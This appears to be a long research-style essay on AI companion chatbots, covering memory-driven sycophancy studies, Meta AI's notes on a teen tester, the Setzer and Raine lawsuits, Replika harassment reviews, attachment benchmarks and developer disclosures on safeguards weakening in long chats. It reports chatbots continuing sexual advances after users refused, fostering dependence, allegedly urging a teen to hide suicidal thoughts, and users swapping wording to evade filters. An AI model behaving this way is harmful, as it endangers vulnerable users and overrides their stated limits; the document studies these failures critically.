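People want chatbots to remember what they have told them. When Meta introduced memory for its assistant, it promised replies that were "more useful and relevant to you" (*Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant*, 2025). Someone who has told a companion about a bereavement may not want to explain it again every evening, and a vegetarian does not want recipes for beef. When an app does not provide this continuity, some users work hard to create it themselves. They write recaps, as JanitorAI advises, or paste in text to restore a persona, as in some of Moore and colleagues' logs.

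Memory can also improve answers. In Bensal and colleagues' chats where the user had been right and the model wrong, notes from the three memory systems led the model to correct 72 to 87 per cent of its mistakes on moral questions. A fix that made models ignore their notes would lose this benefit.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how much filtering a model's notes harms its answers, using 100 questions that it could answer well only with those notes. Their filter passed on only notes that were similar enough to the question. As they made it stricter, average failure rates fell from 50 per cent to zero for leakage and from 88 to 14 per cent for sycophancy. But failures on the questions that needed memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, because the filter was withholding almost all the notes. When a language model chose the notes instead, failures on those questions rose much less, but leakage fell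 only to 31 per cent and sycophancy barely changed.

In Bensal and colleagues' tests, all on Mem0, changes to extraction had a better trade-off between sycophancy and recall. A warning that notes may reflect opinions or misconceptions lowered sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0 to 26.5 per cent, but slightly reduced accuracy on a separate recall test. Extracting notes from both sides of the chat lowered sycophancy to 20.3 per cent, and replacing the notes with a prose summary lowered it to 12.8 per cent. Both of these changes slightly improved recall.

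Neither memory method is ready for a companion app. Taking notes from both sides of the conversation often merged the user's mistaken belief and the assistant's correction into one contradictory opinion, which the system attributed to the user. The summaries preserved who had objected to what, but the system had no way to update them, so they would probably accumulate contradictions over a long relationship.

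Mao and colleagues also tested whether a user can correct the memory afterwards, using one model, MiniMax-M3, in both agent programs. In the first program, taking the claim back in conversation lowered the failure rate on questions in the same domain only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Asking the agent to correct or delete the saved note lowered it to 30.3 per cent, and telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8 per cent.

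Taking a claim back had a small effect in Mao and colleagues' study but a large one in Bensal and colleagues' experiment, possibly because of timing. Bensal and colleagues' simulated users changed their minds before the system extracted any notes, whereas Mao and colleagues' users did so after the agent had written one. The studies also used different systems and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. If timing is the reason, Maya's objection would work better in the chat where the jealousy appears than a week later, when she would have to find the note and change it.

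Even after two requests to edit the notes, about three-quarters of the saved claims remained, although the answers relied on them less. The edits may have weakened the wording without removing the claims.

A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the note. It reduced saving from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent of runs, and failures from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. If each note had the average effect found across the benchmark, the drop in saving would explain only about half of the six-point fall in failures. The instruction may also have made the remaining notes more cautious, since fewer of them overstated the claim.

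### What Meta AI saved about a teenage tester

The most detailed published example of the intimate notes a deployed chatbot saves comes from tests of Meta AI, the assistant on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. *Meta AI*, a risk assessment released in August 2025 by the US non-profit Common Sense Media, reproduces what the assistant saved from one long chat with a tester posing as a teenage girl.

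The list has 27 short statements in the first person. About half concern weight, eating or appearance, including "I am starving all the time" and "I don't feel hunger anymore". Others are harmless details, such as having blonde hair or being a new student. One reads "My friends say I talk to you too much". The tester was playing a part, so the system saved role-played remarks as facts.

Common Sense Media argues that the memory became "fixated" on the most dangerous details, citing as evidence that it left out the tester's love for her sister and her interest in history class. That is possible, but the tester deliberately raised sensitive subjects, and Common Sense Media does not report how much of the chat concerned each one. If half the conversation was about weight, a system with no bias toward dangerous details would produce a similar list.

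A clearer fault is that the list records two very different weights, each as the girl's current one, with no dates. A model couldn't infer from it that she was losing weight fast, which is the most important fact about her. With dates, the same notes could have prompted a warning instead of more diet advice. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry warning signs forward in this way.

Common Sense Media also reports that Meta AI brought these details up each time the tester used the account. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the organisation that the chatbot had brought up suicide plans again in later conversations without being prompted. This comes closest to showing escalation through memory in a chatbot that teenagers use, but it is hard to weigh because neither document gives a count or compares the later chats with chats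 from an account without saved notes. Torney says *The Washington Post* reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results, but he does not specify whether these included the memory results.

Meta has since changed the product. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) reports new safety tools for teenagers, including alerts to parents when a chat suggests a risk of suicide. The 2025 results may therefore no longer describe how Meta AI behaves.

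The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company designed features to foster psychological dependence, including a persistent memory that accumulated intimate details about him. The allegation concerns design and intent, so a court could accept it without establishing how much the saved notes, rather than the long conversations themselves, affected what ChatGPT wrote.

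### The missing test for possessiveness

The three benchmarks and Jain and colleagues' study mostly measure whether a model accepts a user's claim, excuses the user's conduct or brings up a note where it does not belong. None of them scores jealousy, sexual pressure, threats or attempts to isolate the user. Agreeableness could lead to some of these behaviors. For example, a model whose notes include that Maya finds jealousy sweet might act jealous to please her. But a more agreeable companion might also give way at once when she objects, which would make it less controlling.

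The notes in these experiments also describe the user, while a companion app may save notes about the character and the relationship. A note such as "Maya believes that partners should be jealous" contains a claim the model can accept or dispute. A note such as "Rowan gets jealous when Maya goes out" works more like an addition to the persona prompt, and a model playing Rowan has little reason to dispute it. Notes about the character and the relationship could therefore have a stronger effect than the ones researchers have tested, but nobody appears to have published a measurement.

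A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could keep Rowan's persona prompt and Maya's message about lunch with Tom the same and vary only what the model reads between them: nothing, a harmless note about her job, the note about jealousy, or the full transcript of the chat that produced that note. Raters who did not know what the model had read would then score several hundred replies for possessiveness. Adding a version with a note that Maya had asked Rowan to stop being jealous would show whether memory can also carry a user's limits into later conversations.

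## Is the user or the companion driving the escalation?

Either the user or the companion can drive the escalation, and how far a user can push it depends heavily on the model. Some users rewrite replies to make them more explicit, while others report that the companion kept making sexual advances after they said no. When researchers put the same pressure on eight models, some became much more intimate and others hardly changed. Nobody has measured how much each side contributes in ordinary companion chats.

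### What evidence would settle it

The user may be driving the escalation, with the model following their hints and requests. The companion may instead be driving it because of its training, its persona prompt or the app's design, even when the user wants something else. Or each may be responding to the other, so that a warm message draws a warmer reply, which draws an even warmer message.

A chat log in which both sides grow more intense fits any of these accounts. Suppose the companion replies at c times the intensity of the user's last message, and the user answers at u times the intensity of the companion's reply. Then:

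`intensity after n exchanges = starting intensity × (c × u)ⁿ`

Suppose each companion reply is c times as intense as the user message before it, and each user message is u times as intense as the companion reply before it. With c = 1.2 and u = 0.9, the user tones things down slightly every time, but the intensity still grows by 8 per cent per exchange and is 4.7 times as high after 20 exchanges. Swapping the two numbers gives the same growth, but with the user escalating and the companion toning things down. If c is 1.1 and u is 0.9, c × u is 0.99 and the intensity slowly falls. When each side responds to the other, a small change in either one can stop the escalation, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage each side caused.

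To tell whether the user or the companion is driving the escalation, researchers have to change one side's behavior while holding the other's fixed. If the user is driving it, replies should stay mild whenever the user's messages do, and very different models should all escalate with the same pushy user. If the companion is driving it, replies should become more intense even when the user is neutral or objects. If each influences the other, changing either side's behavior should change what the other does next.

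ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group, recorded 296 instances of grooming and sexual exploitation when testers used Character.AI through accounts posing as children. A count like this does not show which side introduced the sexual content, although others could check the group's published transcripts. Researchers also need records of rerolls and edits, because users can steer the conversation with either one without leaving a trace in their own messages.

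### The edited replies in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI characters, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

The best-known claim that a user drove the escalation comes from Character.AI. In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said an investigation had found "a number of instances" in which the user rewrote a character's replies to make them explicit. He said the most sexually graphic replies "were not originated by the Character".

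If this is accurate, Setzer wrote some of the sexual content himself, and his words then became part of the model's context as its own earlier replies. But the claim covers only the explicit replies, not the romance or the final exchange, in which, by Garcia's account, her son asked what would happen if he came home right now and the character urged him to. Ruoti's statement also doesn't give the number of edits or describe the original replies, so it leaves unclear whether Setzer introduced the sexual content or made replies that were already sexual more graphic.

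Garcia does not appear to have publicly answered the editing claim directly. In written testimony to a US Senate committee in September 2025, Garcia (2025) attached examples of explicit messages that she said her son had received from chatbots, and called them sexual abuse. Tech Justice Law, which represents the parents, alleges that characters sent Garcia's son romantic messages and that one urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with "other women". It also alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, a character repeatedly brought the conversation back to suicide. These allegations describe a companion that drove the escalation, but they mostly concern different messages from the ones Ruoti described, so both sides could be partly right.

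The same legal team gave a more direct answer in another case, filed in December 2024 for two Texas families. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), Character.AI puts an "edited" label on replies that users have changed, and the lawyers said nobody had edited any of the chat logs cited in the Texas suit. This isn't evidence about Setzer's chats, but it suggests that the company's records could have shown whether any replies in them were edited.

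No court made a finding on it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let several claims proceed, including one for wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so her ruling did not establish what the characters wrote or whether they caused his death.

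The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026), the filings did not disclose the terms. No trial has tested the company's claim about editing.

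### Replika's advances after users objected

The largest body of evidence of companions driving the escalation comes from user complaints. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika posted on the Google Play Store between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240, leaving 800.

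In 177 of the 800, users described persistent advances, sometimes after they had said "no" or "stop". In 85, users described safety measures that failed. Some had downvoted the advances, and others had set the relationship to friend or sibling. One had chosen the brother setting to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. By their own accounts, these users were steering away from sex, so user steering is a poor explanation for the advances.

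Another 79 reviews complained of advances early in the conversation. At the seventh message, the chatbot offered to show one user blurred lingerie pictures because it "missed" the user. The user is unlikely to have steered the chatbot into this so early, but it isn't escalation over a long conversation either. Some advances may have been sales tactics, since 93 reviewers described romantic or sexual approaches that led to an offer of a paid subscription.

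The timing of complaints also suggests that the product drove the escalation. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters became able to send selfies. They peaked at 2.97 per cent of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, and fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023.) Users' wishes probably didn't change that quickly, although news coverage of Replika's sexual behaviour may have prompted some complaints.

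These reviews cannot show how often Replika harassed people, and the true rate could be higher or lower than they suggest. The 800 complaints make up 2.3 per cent of the negative reviews in the sample, not of users or conversations. People who welcomed the advances had no reason to complain, and some who hated them may have deleted the app without writing a review. The filters excluded favourable reviews that mentioned an advance in passing, along with the longest reviews, which were the most likely to describe a conversation in detail. The researchers checked only 500 of the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not flag.

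Reviews also leave out the transcript, so we can't see whether an angry user flirted first, and 317 of the 800 complaints were too short to show the circumstances. Still, dozens of people independently described Replika ignoring the same settings and refusals, which is good evidence that the failure was real.

### The same pressure on eight models

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) held the user's side roughly constant and changed the model. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adult users, including a recently widowed retiree and a student who wanted help with homework. Its instructions were to treat the chatbot increasingly as a person, express growing affection, depend on it more and more, or do all three. In a control condition, the same four users talked to the chatbot without becoming attached.

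The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A judging model scored every reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

When the user applied all three kinds of pressure, six of the eight models scored significantly higher than in the control condition. The rise was 0.85 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.24 for GPT-5. For the two Claude models it was 0.04 and 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. Affection alone raised every model's affection score, by amounts ranging from 0.13 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.06 for Gemini 3 Flash.

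The simulated users had the same instructions whichever model they talked to, so their pressure cannot by itself explain these differences. The pressure clearly mattered, because most models scored lower without it, but some models escalated much more than others in response. By the twelfth exchange, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5, while both Claude models scored below 0.5. GPT-5 was warmer than in the control condition, but its scores hardly climbed during the conversation, so it responded to the user without escalating.

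A second judge, GPT-5.2, found a significant rise in only four models. It rarely gave a score of 0, which raised the control scores and left less room for a difference. In 7 of 24 comparisons, the two judges disagreed about whether the pressure had raised or lowered the score. But they ranked the models almost identically, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. No human rated the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4 was both the simulated user and the main judge.

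CoMPASS also tests only how the chatbot responds to the user, not how the user responds to the chatbot. Its simulated user had to keep escalating even if the chatbot expressed concern or suggested talking to other people, and could give up only after repeated refusals. A real person might back off after one gentle refusal, or go further after a loving reply. In the calculation above, CoMPASS estimates something like c, while its instructions to the simulated user largely fix u in advance.

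Some evidence suggests that companions influence users too. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study of Reddit posts that appeared to be by teenagers, one user wrote that a character acted upset when told they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because the chatbot seemed hurt, despite knowing it wasn't real. Singh and colleagues also cite a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which persistent agreement can draw even a perfectly rational user into delusion. In Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots often returned a user's romantic interest within three messages. Together, these results make mutual escalation plausible, but no experiment has yet measured influence in both directions in the same companion conversations.

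The eight models were general assistants without a romantic persona prompt, and CoMPASS doesn't test whether a companion makes advances unprompted, as reviewers said Replika did. Twelve exchanges may also be too few to show escalation. In one preliminary run of 36 turns, an older Grok model called the user "my beloved" and supported their choice to live entirely for it, but a single run can't show how common that is.

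### How chatbots respond to real users

In real conversations, researchers can't fix the user's messages, but they can compare replies to similar ones. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, did this with about 47,000 turns from Character.AI, Replika and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. A language model sorted the user's messages into five states, such as internal distress or seeking help. It sorted the replies into seven types, such as advice, emotional validation and follow-up questions. The researchers then estimated each chatbot's response policy:

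`π(a | s) = probability of reply type a when the user is in state s`

They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour. On conversations held back for testing, the resulting policy predicted replies about as well overall as a smoothed count of how often each type of reply followed each state, so it can be read as roughly a table of those counts.

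A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each chatbot action a when the user is in state s, which helps separate the chatbot's behavior from the user's. If replies changed only because users had become more distressed, the mix of user states would change but the policy would not. In the GPT-4.1 data, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with persistent memory. When users expressed internal distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The mix of user states stayed much the same, and the decline remained when the researchers held that mix at its first-week level.

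The chatbot's replies therefore changed even though the broad kinds of message it received did not. Replies that set limits or referred the user to outside help became more common, so GPT-4.1 grew more distant with distressed users rather than more intimate or possessive. The users may still have changed in ways that five categories can't capture, for instance by disclosing more painful things. Chu and colleagues say that their estimates describe how the systems respond but don't explain why.

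Two other results suggest that both the user and the chatbot contribute. Predictions improved when the researchers considered the chatbot's previous type of reply as well as the user's current state, as one would expect if models imitate themselves. And when users asked for help, GPT-4.1 gave more warmth and less advice to those who had reported a strong bond with AI companions before the study began. The study's chatbot couldn't have created that bond, so these users probably brought something to the conversation that drew warmer replies. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

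The study has the least evidence on romantic characters like Rowan, because the researchers removed role-play disconnected from the user's real identity. That left only 98 conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika.

### Users steer in both directions

Character.AI users on Reddit complain both that characters go too far and that they don't go far enough. One user in Kieserman and colleagues' material wrote, "All I did was give a single compliment and then she immediately proposed." Others found flirtation in family role-play disturbing. But users far more commonly complained of too little sexual content, often because a filter had cut off a reply halfway through. Some swapped advice on wording that would get past the filters.

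Reddit posts show that a companion's behaviour can have opposing causes within the same product. The model may steer a conversation towards sex while the company's filter blocks it, and one user may try to stop the model's sexual replies while another tries to get past the filter. Like reviews, though, these posts can't show what most users want.

Users can also edit a bot's replies to either escalate or de-escalate. One poster in Namvarpour and colleagues' study said that bots kept making unwanted advances and physically restraining the poster's character, so they sometimes had to rewrite the bot's message. Another said a chatbot had replied to "stop" by saying it would continue. The researchers inferred that the posters were teenagers and paraphrased their words to protect them, so these accounts can illustrate the behavior but not measure it.

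An "edited" label therefore doesn't show who was escalating. If Maya replaced Rowan's "you'd tell him no" with "have a nice lunch", the log would show that she had rewritten the reply, although Rowan had been the possessive one. To interpret Setzer's edits, a court would have needed the text before and after each change and the character's next reply.

### Does a user's steering remove the developer's responsibility?

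The user arguably drives the escalation in some cases. Someone who adds an explicit sentence to a character's reply wrote that sentence, and few people would blame the maker of a word processor for what a customer writes with it. An adult who works around a filter to write dark fiction has also made a deliberate choice. If developers were held responsible for every such choice, they might restrict everyone, and Kieserman and colleagues suggest that heavy restrictions could send users to less regulated platforms.

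According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character.AI argued in its court defence that a victory for Garcia would restrict the public's right to receive speech. It also argued that the law on defective products doesn't cover services of this kind or intangible ideas.

The word-processor comparison fails because Character.AI's model continues the story from the edited line, which a word processor does not do. The company also provides the edit button and decides how the model treats edited text. Kieserman and colleagues draw a similar contrast between fan-fiction sites, which host stories people have written, and chatbot platforms, which generate part of the story.

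Judge Conway's order focused on this kind of design choice. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she wrote that "these harmful interactions were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the defects existed or whether Setzer's edits reduced the company's liability.

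Users don't agree on whom to blame for unwanted replies. Some Reddit users blamed Character.AI, and others blamed the people who had created the characters. One asked another user what that person had done to make a bot so aggressive. Some creators put disclaimers in their characters' greetings because they could not fully control what the characters would write.

The user and the developer can share responsibility for escalation if it takes both a user who pushes and a model that goes along. The developer's share depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm and prevented it by reasonable means. User steering is easy to foresee on an app that invites people to edit replies. The CoMPASS results suggest that prevention is possible, since some models kept their boundaries under pressure that moved others a long way. A developer could fairly answer that those models were general assistants,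 and that a companion that resisted every push would be useless for the fiction many adults want.

That answer is much weaker when the user is a child. A 14-year-old who makes a reply more explicit has steered the conversation, but the developer still controls whether its model continues in that direction.

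## What did developers disclose in 2025 about safeguards in long conversations?

In August 2025, OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, but it gave no figures. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had published results from tests of longer conversations, in which their newer models did better than their older ones. Each company designed and ran its own tests, and neither tested a dedicated companion app.

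### Microsoft's five-question limit

Microsoft had described a similar problem two and a half years earlier. On 15 February 2023, about a week after launching its Bing chatbot, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside the tone Microsoft wanted. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the tone of the person writing to it.

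Two days later Microsoft limited each session to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day. After the fifth answer, the user had to start again with an empty transcript. According to Microsoft, the vast majority of people found what they wanted within five questions, and only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. Microsoft raised the session limit to six within a week and kept raising it over the following months.

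A limit like this works even if nobody knows why long chats go wrong, because the model never processes a long transcript. A search engine loses little from this, but a companion app that restarted the conversation after every five messages would lose most of what its users want.

### OpenAI's admission in August 2025

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

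A chat does not change the model's weights, so its training does not degrade, but the training's influence on the next reply can weaken. OpenAI did not explain why. The failure in OpenAI's hotline example could result from the model imitating its own earlier replies, its instructions losing influence, a persistent user or a worsening crisis.

OpenAI also did not say in the post how long a "long" interaction is, how often safeguards fail in one, or how much more often they fail than in a short one. Its wording would fit a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Salmani and Lewis found large declines when they followed three open models to their 51st reply, but their results can't provide the missing figures for ChatGPT.

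OpenAI wrote only about ChatGPT and did not discuss companion apps or romantic role-play. It also said that the classifiers meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimate how serious it is, a second weakness unrelated to conversation length. Some failures in long chats may therefore have been just as likely in short ones.

OpenAI said it was also researching how to keep safeguards working across separate conversations, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then opened another. OpenAI made further changes in May 2026.

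### Two explanations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on the day the post appeared (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The post does not name him, but OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share more information sooner than planned. A spokesperson repeated to Gizmodo, almost word for word, the statement about safeguards degrading. The Raines' original *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

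The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how their 16-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT changed over about seven months. He began using it regularly in September 2024, mainly for homework. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and grief. From January 2025, his parents allege, it discussed methods of suicide with him. They say it later urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April.

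This resembles the failure OpenAI described, but the Raines blame the company's decisions and say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. They say OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. According to the Raines, their son's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

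If safeguards weakened as chats grew longer, the same message should get a safe answer in a new chat and a worse one after a long transcript. If the instructions were at fault, the answer should be poor in both cases, and restoring the old rule should improve both. Both explanations could be true, since weak instructions might fail faster in a long chat. The timing of the February change can't show which explanation is right, because a boy whose crisis was deepening might have written more, and more often about self-harm, under either set of rules.

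The seven months also included many separate conversations. OpenAI's statement about safeguards degrading mainly concerns a single long conversation, whereas the Raines say that persistent memory helped ChatGPT become their son's closest confidant. To find out whether conversation length or memory mattered more, an expert would need the full logs, including where each conversation began and what notes the model received at the start.

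OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teen's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he started using it.

Those 100 referrals are consistent with the August post. A chatbot whose safeguards were weakening might recommend a hotline dozens of times early on and then stop, or keep recommending it while also answering dangerous questions. A more useful figure would be the share of his messages about self-harm that received a safe reply each month.

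### OpenAI's 95 per cent figure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) followed two months after the August post. The company had updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. It had also built a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and selected because they were more likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations.

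According to a chart caption in the post, the test consisted of long conversations with requests for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The caption also describes the October version of GPT-5 as safer, with safety that held up better over long conversations. This is evidence of progress on an important but narrow risk. A model could refuse every such request and still tell a lonely user that nobody else understands them.

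In August, OpenAI admitted that the problem could happen in real use but gave no failure rate, so the October figure cannot be used to measure how much ChatGPT has improved. That figure also comes from conversations chosen for their difficulty, and OpenAI warned that error rates on its hard tests are "not representative of average production traffic". It uses such tests because the relevant conversations are rare. It estimates that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

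In the same post, OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5 scored 91 per cent on a general set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Its score for long conversations was higher, at over 95 per cent. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is safer in long conversations than in others, because the two sets probably differ in difficulty and OpenAI may have scored them differently.

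The word "reliability" is also ambiguous. If it means the share of conversations with no unsafe reply, up to 5 in 100 hard conversations went wrong. If it means the share of individual replies that were safe, the result is much worse for a long conversation. With a 95 per cent chance of a safe reply each time and independent replies, the chance of getting through 50 replies without a failure is:

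`0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08`

On that reading, 92 per cent of conversations of 50 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. The true figure would differ because real replies are not independent. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know the unit and the conversation length. The text of the post doesn't state either of these or the number of conversations in the set.

Selecting conversations that are likely to fail can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on a random 20 per cent of conversations, and a tester keeps only those in which the old one failed. The new model would then succeed on about 80 per cent of them, although it is no safer than the old one. The tester could catch the mistake by running the old model again, since it would also succeed on about 80 per cent. OpenAI did not say how it judged which conversations were likely to fail,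 so it is unclear whether this affected its result.

OpenAI estimated that, in real use, replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully comply with its policy had become 65 per cent less common, but it did not break this figure down by conversation length. Since most conversations are short, a large improvement in short ones could produce nearly all of that drop even if long ones had hardly changed. OpenAI also cautioned that later measurements may not be comparable with these, because its methods will keep changing.

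### Anthropic's three tests

In late 2025, Anthropic published a post on user wellbeing with separate test results for single messages, longer conversations and conversations already under way. All three tests concern suicide and self-harm. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Multi-turn scenario | Prefilled real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
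| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

Opus 4.1 handled single messages almost as well as its successors, so a developer that ran only that test would have seen little to fix. In the multi-turn test, it responded inappropriately in 44 per cent of scenarios, compared with 14 per cent for Opus 4.5.

The single messages and multi-turn scenarios test different things, so the fall from 97.2 to 56 per cent does not measure how far Opus 4.1's safeguards weakened with length. The single messages in the table are requests that clearly involve risk, such as someone in crisis asking for methods of self-harm. The multi-turn scenarios vary in severity, and a model can fail by being overbearing, refusing too much or not asking a clarifying question, so it might lose marks even if all its answers are safe.

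A longer conversation also offers more chances to fail. In an invented example, a scenario has ten replies, one bad reply fails it, and each reply is as reliable as the model's answers to single messages. Opus 4.5 would then pass:

`0.986¹⁰ ≈ 0.87`

That is close to its actual 86 per cent, so its lower score in longer conversations does not necessarily mean that its replies got worse as the conversations went on. The same calculation gives 75 per cent for Opus 4.1, well above its actual 56 per cent. Either its behaviour deteriorated or it was worse at the subtler skills that the scenarios test. Scores for each successive reply would help to show which explanation is right.

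Anthropic ran all these tests without the system prompt that normally precedes a conversation on Claude.ai, to see the model's underlying tendencies. The website also has a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with sources of help. The published rates therefore describe the models rather than the whole product, which may be safer.

### Recovering from a conversation that has gone wrong

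For the prefilling test, Anthropic used real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which people had talked about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. An older Claude model had written the replies and had sometimes handled the conversation badly. Anthropic then had newer models continue these conversations.

Anthropic says this makes it harder for the model to change direction, because it tries to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said. The company compares the task to "steering a ship that's already moving". It is describing self-imitation as a known difficulty in testing. On the same test, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36 per cent of the time and its replacement, Opus 4.5, 91 per cent. Training can evidently overcome much of a bad transcript's influence, at least when the subject is suicide.

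The test doesn't show how often a newer model would get into such a conversation in the first place. For a conversation to stay bad, two things have to happen:

`share that stay bad = share that go wrong × share not recovered`

In Anthropic's prefilling test, Opus 4.5 failed to respond appropriately 9 per cent of the time. If 1 in 100 of its own sensitive conversations went wrong and it recovered at the rate in the test, about 9 in 10,000 would stay bad. If 1 in 10 went wrong, about 9 in 1,000 would. Anthropic's result doesn't show how often conversations go wrong, and it gives only a rough recovery rate, because some of the older replies were probably fine and left the new model nothing to recover from. Opus 4.5 did better on this test than in the multi-turn scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 did worse, so prefilling is not simply a harder version of the same test.

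Anthropic's models recovered from sycophancy much less often. The company gave them a broad range of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and recorded how often they corrected course appropriately. Opus 4.5 did so in 10 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in 37 per cent. Anthropic had not filtered these conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. Even so, it concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement.

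The same models did well when they started conversations from scratch. In an automated audit, one Claude model played out worrying scenarios with another over dozens of exchanges. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. These results are compatible with the low rates of recovery, because a model may rarely start flattering someone but still continue flattery from earlier replies presented as its own.

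Anthropic attributes the low recovery rates to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A companion developer would face a harder trade-off, because warmth is much of what it sells.

The sycophancy test is probably a better guide to companions like Rowan than the suicide test. A mention of suicide is a clear signal that the developer has trained the model to respond to, and Maya's message about lunch contains nothing like it. To recover, the model would have to detect that its own affectionate manner had become controlling, even though she might still be enjoying it.

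### Later tests and other companies

Multi-turn tests have since become a regular part of Anthropic's safety reports. Its *System Card* (2026), the technical report for Claude Opus 4.6, has a section on multi-turn testing and another on user wellbeing that covers suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. The company says it made several safeguard tests harder because models were approaching the top score on the old ones. The harder tests are more informative about new models, but because the tests changed, a lower score in 2026 may not indicate a less safe model.

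Results also depend on which behaviour a test measures. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as well aligned, with about as little misaligned behaviour overall as Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 broke at least one rule in most of *EUDAIMONIA*'s short conversations. Some of those rules forbid behaviour that a developer might tolerate or even want. A company's score for handling suicide risk can't replace a test of how a chatbot behaves as a friend or partner.

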